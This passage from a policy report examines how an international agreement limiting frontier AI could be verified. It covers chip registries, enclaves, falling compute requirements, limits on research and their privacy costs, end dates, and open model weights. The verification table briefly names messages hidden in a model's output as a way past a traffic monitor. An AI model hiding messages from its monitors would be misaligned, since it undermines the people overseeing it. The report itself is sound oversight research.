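Much of the equipment for simple checks is already on sale, but the methods that would reveal least are the least mature.

| Part of the system | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection and chip counts | Possible now with access | Reveals sites and equipment |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Exist | Customers can split their work |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposed, but feasible soon | Chips sold earlier |
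| Location checks by signal delay | Feasible soon, with early commercial software | Stolen keys |
| Power meters | Exist | Cannot exclude much hidden work by themselves |
| Enclaves | On sale | Trust in the manufacturer, and attacks by the owner |
| Recomputing training segments | Research prototypes | Forged records |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research prototypes | Cost for large models |
| Traffic-fingerprinting gateway | Software simulation | Messages hidden in a model's output |
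| Jointly trusted data centre | Proposed | Agreement on who builds and guards it |
| Work counters and off-switches inside chips | Proposed | Years of development, and political resistance |

Wasil and colleagues divide verification methods into those that need no access, those that need the suspected state's permission, and those that need rules about hardware. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on intelligence and on visits the host agrees to. Within a few years, governments could add trial inspections, meters and a small trusted cluster, then let inspectors see less as the newer methods prove reliable. Ansari warns against waiting for the best hardware, because by the time it is ready, more countries may be able to make advanced chips that lack it.

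## Whether monitoring must reach individuals as costs fall

Monitors can use hashes, meters and inspectors to check a data centre only if they know where it is. These checks also help only while a violation takes more chips than a small group can own. If dangerous AI eventually needs much less computing power, governments will have to choose between missing violations and monitoring much smaller owners, perhaps including individuals.

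### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They ask what happens to each task as a violation requires fewer chips.

Keeping monitored chips compliant becomes more expensive as more actors become capable of a violation, but it doesn't become much harder in principle. Inspectors check each chip individually, and if too much doubt remains, the operator can cut the power to the whole site. Tracking new chips also remains workable because so few factories make them. If less advanced chips became good enough for a violation, someone could make them in a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

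As costs fall, the first part of monitoring to fail is the search for hidden capacity. Smaller facilities have fewer staff, leave fewer records and look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have more buildings to check.

| Chips (H100s) | Power use | Data centres worldwide above this size | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly, unless someone is hiding it |
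| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Not reliably |

Millions of ordinary commercial customers also draw about 0.1 MW each, so electricity use would not single out a site of that size. The exact point at which detection fails is uncertain, but detection gets harder as power use falls.

In theory, monitors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because every new chip afterwards goes to a monitored site. This advantage weakens as advanced AI requires fewer chips, because a hidden stock too small to matter in the first year may be large enough in the fifth. About a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 125,000 clusters of eight.

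Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, which contain 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips compliant, 11 for tracking new chips and only eight for finding hidden ones. They think progress may be harder on finding hidden chips than on the other two tasks, so more research might not correct the imbalance. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards. If those cards became powerful enough for a violation, a complete chip registry would have to include people who play video games.

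### From 10,000 chips to eight

Suppose that a violation takes 10,000 H100s today. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and the strictest agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would start monitoring at 16. Going from 10,000 chips to eight is a factor of 1,250. If better methods divide the computing needed by g every year, the time this takes is

years = ln(1,250) / ln(g)

With a threefold improvement each year, it takes about 6.5 years. With a sixfold improvement, it takes about four.

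The threefold rate roughly matches a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). The sixfold rate comes from a newer estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), though that paper uses threefold in its own, deliberately cautious projection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a common scale of ability and found faster progress than earlier studies had, though its estimate is broadly consistent with theirs.

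Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The published estimates he collected, with their margins of error, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers can match an ability someone has already achieved. This is the relevant rate for a small violator, who does not need to be first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay thought 60 was too high but three was too low.

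| Yearly improvement | Years from 10,000 chips to eight |
|---|---|
| 2× | 10.3 |
| 3× | 6.5 |
| 6× | 4.0 |
| 10× | 3.1 |
| 60× | 1.7 |

All these rates are based on little data. Developers often keep secret how much computing they use for training, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. Ho concedes that one of his papers has a flaw, found by a critic, that could make its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. He also suspects that some measured progress comes from training models to do well on tests.

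The calculation assumes that the dangerous level of ability stays fixed, that researchers keep making improvements after the agreement starts, and that everyone can use those improvements. If a violation requires 100,000 chips today, the number needed takes about two years longer to fall to eight at the threefold rate. If a violator trains for a year instead of 58 days, it needs a sixth as many chips, and the number falls to eight about 1.7 years sooner.

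Chips also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that would cut the cost of a violation by a factor of 4.5 each year, and by a factor of 1,250 in less than five years. An agreement that limited chip production might slow the part of this decline that comes from cheaper chips.

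### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most important assumption is that an improvement helps a small cluster as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing well-known improvements from small language models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. Earlier work had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the team could account for a less than 100-fold gain.

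Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the older network to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. The second change was a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data.

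A hundredfold gain over 11 years averages about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 chips to eight would take 17 years, giving governments much longer to prepare. But the experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, while a single server with eight H100s running at full speed for 58 days performs about 4 × 10^22, which is far from small by the study's standards. Epoch AI's Ho calculates from the same results that progress at around 10^23 FLOP was about 2.2 times a year, which gives roughly nine years but requires extrapolating from the experiments across five powers of ten.

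The study also leaves out most of the effect of better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for the bulk of recent progress. One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% as much computing to train. Small developers can benefit from this if someone else has built the large model and lets them use it.

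*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that past progress may have favoured large training runs simply because companies were building ever larger models. A limit on computing could lead researchers to look for methods that work well on a few chips. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues, however, that developers with little computing will catch up more slowly if leading companies keep their improvements secret, but will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely.

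### Research on a single server

Governments could try to slow the fall in costs by limiting the research that causes it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up the hardware behind the original papers for 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100 chips per research group would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The Transformer's inventors used a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

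Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically. His figures could understate how much computing research needs, because published papers rarely mention failed experiments and often leave large-scale tests to others. The Epoch AI guest article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the biggest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Requirements are also rising, and if the trend in Barnett's data continues, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with less computing would probably learn to use it more carefully.

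In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. He thinks new methods are almost impossible to take back once they exist. He also thinks controls based on computing would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

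A limit on research is harder to reconcile with privacy than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a limit on research they have to learn what people are working on.

### Twenty-eight ways to verify limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with such a ban. Scher, who works at MIRI, as Barnett does, takes no position on exactly which research to ban. He groups the measures by purpose, but sorting them by who would be monitored makes their effect on privacy clearer.

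| Who or what is watched | Measures |
|---|---|
| Companies and other declared organisations (9) | AI review of code; resident auditors; records on request; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; tests for unexplained gains in ability; checks on chip design software; checks on chip factories |
| Chips (5) | Review of training methods; review of training data; classification of the work chips do; screening of what users ask models and what models answer; permission to run only approved models |
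| Known researchers, officials and suspects (6) | Interviews; lie detection; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; intelligence on known high-risk targets; international search warrants |
| Unknown persons (2) | Intelligence work to find unknown projects; sting operations |
| Nobody in particular (6) | Channels for whistleblowers; public statements by leaders; education of researchers; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

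Half of the measures concern organisations and chips, and several have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor could do a similar job at a company, and software could read the company's code and report only possible violations, so no inspector would have to see the rest. Somebody would still have to check that the software reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

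Paying whistleblowers is among the least intrusive options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for secret AI projects, with asylum for informants and their families. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective ways to find such projects.

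One of the measures aimed at chips would affect far more people than the table suggests. If AI models could do banned research, inspectors would want software to screen every user request and every model answer. Many AI companies already screen conversations for other forbidden uses, but under an agreement, a worldwide authority would need proof that the screening covered everyone. The system would routinely examine the general population's communications without individual suspicion. Whether it met the definition of a surveillance state would depend on its limits, such as a rule that people may read a conversation only if the software finds a likely violation.

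### Device monitoring, stings and lie detectors

Scher's most intrusive proposals would monitor the researchers themselves. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on the work devices of people in high-risk jobs. Many companies and government agencies already use such software but do not normally let foreign inspectors oversee it. If that were not enough, researchers could be required to work in secure rooms without personal devices, while officials checked network activity and door records. Many people who handle military secrets accept such conditions, but AI researchers are used to sharing code in public.

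In a sting operation, an undercover officer might pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project and see who agrees to join, or offer to rent chips for one. Police already use stings against drug dealers and people who try to buy materials for weapons. In AI, stings could make honest researchers suspicious of job offers and new colleagues, particularly if the line between legal and illegal research were unclear.

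The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look. But if a test wrongly flagged one honest person in ten, testing 30,000 researchers would put about 3,000 innocent people under suspicion. Screening every adult would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

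Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. He expects some to look undesirable on closer inspection, and several still need a lot of technical work. Above all, none of the checks on declared companies and chips would reveal research in a secret data centre. About half of the past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

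### Few researchers, and fewer after a ban

Several facts make it less likely that monitoring would have to reach everyone. Scher thinks it reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people do work that matters to the most advanced AI. His estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. If tens of thousands is right, even strict monitoring of researchers would not cover more than 99.99% of the world's population. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit many of the best researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

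A ban would also deter people, since most researchers have careers to lose and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If a tenfold cut in effort slowed progress tenfold, the 6.5 years in the earlier example would become 65. But progress may not be proportional to effort, since a few talented people could account for much of it, and governments are harder to deter than companies. Scher expects academics and small groups who defied a ban to make slow progress, if any, unless they found a completely new approach.

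Both arguments are much weaker if AI systems take over the research, as Scher expects. A secret project would then need chips but few skilled people, so interviews and lie detectors would be of little use. Watching an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a scientist, and software can record everything the system does. But AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Records of what AI systems do may also reveal much about the people who use them.

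Falling requirements could also expose ordinary internet traffic to monitoring. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many clusters, each of which might be too small for an agreement to monitor. Barnett discusses several responses, including lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, capping their memory, and having internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Searching internet traffic could affect every customer, while a memory cap would affect only the owners of AI chips.

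### Limits with an end date

Restrictions would be easier to accept if they were temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. Of the eight existing agreements or pairs of agreements it reviews, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly say how a single country can leave.

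Finke proposes a five-year agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, which would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

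Good conditions for lifting the restrictions are hard to write. A council of experts might judge the danger most accurately, but governments that disagreed with it would feel they had given up too much sovereignty. A period without serious AI accidents would be easier to verify, but somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident on purpose. A few safe years under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without one.

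Requirements could also fall a long way during a five-year term. If research continued freely, threefold annual improvement would cut a requirement of 10,000 chips to 41 in five years, and sixfold annual improvement would cut it to about one. The members might be ready to raise the cap when it was already too high to prevent a violation. A short agreement can give governments time to prepare for more capable AI, but unless it also slows research, it may leave them with a harder monitoring problem than they started with.

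An end date for the cap would not necessarily end the surveillance. Repeated renewals, for example, kept the American telephone-records programme running. A treaty could set a separate, earlier expiry date for the monitoring of individual researchers and require a new vote to renew it, while chip inspections continued.

### When anyone can download the model

Efficiency gains lower the barrier over several years, but the release of a dangerous model could lower it in a day. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run or modify it without repeating the training. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk.

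Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous, and his plan would let people keep using them. If a dangerous model became public, monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would have to monitor every small cluster capable of running it, which he thinks could be effectively impossible. Withdrawing the model would not help, because thousands of people might already have copies. Even a company that had never released its dangerous model could not prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy.

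The most practical time to act is therefore before release, when only the developer has the weights. A government could require tests at that stage, and would need to watch a few companies instead of millions of users. This would still reduce privacy, because people who run an open model on their own computer don't have to show their questions to anyone, whereas a company's online service can screen them. Barnett's advice to rent out computing remotely instead of selling chips to small buyers would keep the chips in a few large buildings, but it would also put more of people's work where a cloud company could inspect it.

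Controls on release fail if someone steals the model's weights, and Scher doubts that companies could secure them against a well-resourced state. A thief who kept the model secret would be less dangerous than one who published it, but other governments could not easily confirm that there were no other copies.

### Falling costs in biology

The price of made-to-order DNA fell a thousandfold between 2002 and 2024, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is much slower than the estimated threefold yearly fall for AI training. Buyers also still need laboratory skill to use the DNA, whatever its price.

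Cheap DNA is also easier to control than cheap computing in one respect, because a customer who wants a new sequence normally has to place a new order, which the supplier can refuse. Someone who owns enough chips can start another training run without asking anybody. Desktop DNA synthesisers could remove this difference if manufacturers sold them without a working screening lock.

AI could add to the biological risk if a model can replace some of the missing laboratory skill, though the trial with mid-2025 models found no clear sign of this. Ho worries that soon after leading models can help beginners make biological weapons, the beginners will have enough computing to train such models themselves. Even with such a model, an attacker who needed synthetic DNA would still have to obtain it, so DNA screening would be useful even after controls on computing had failed. Screening also would not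 require monitoring what people do on their own computers.
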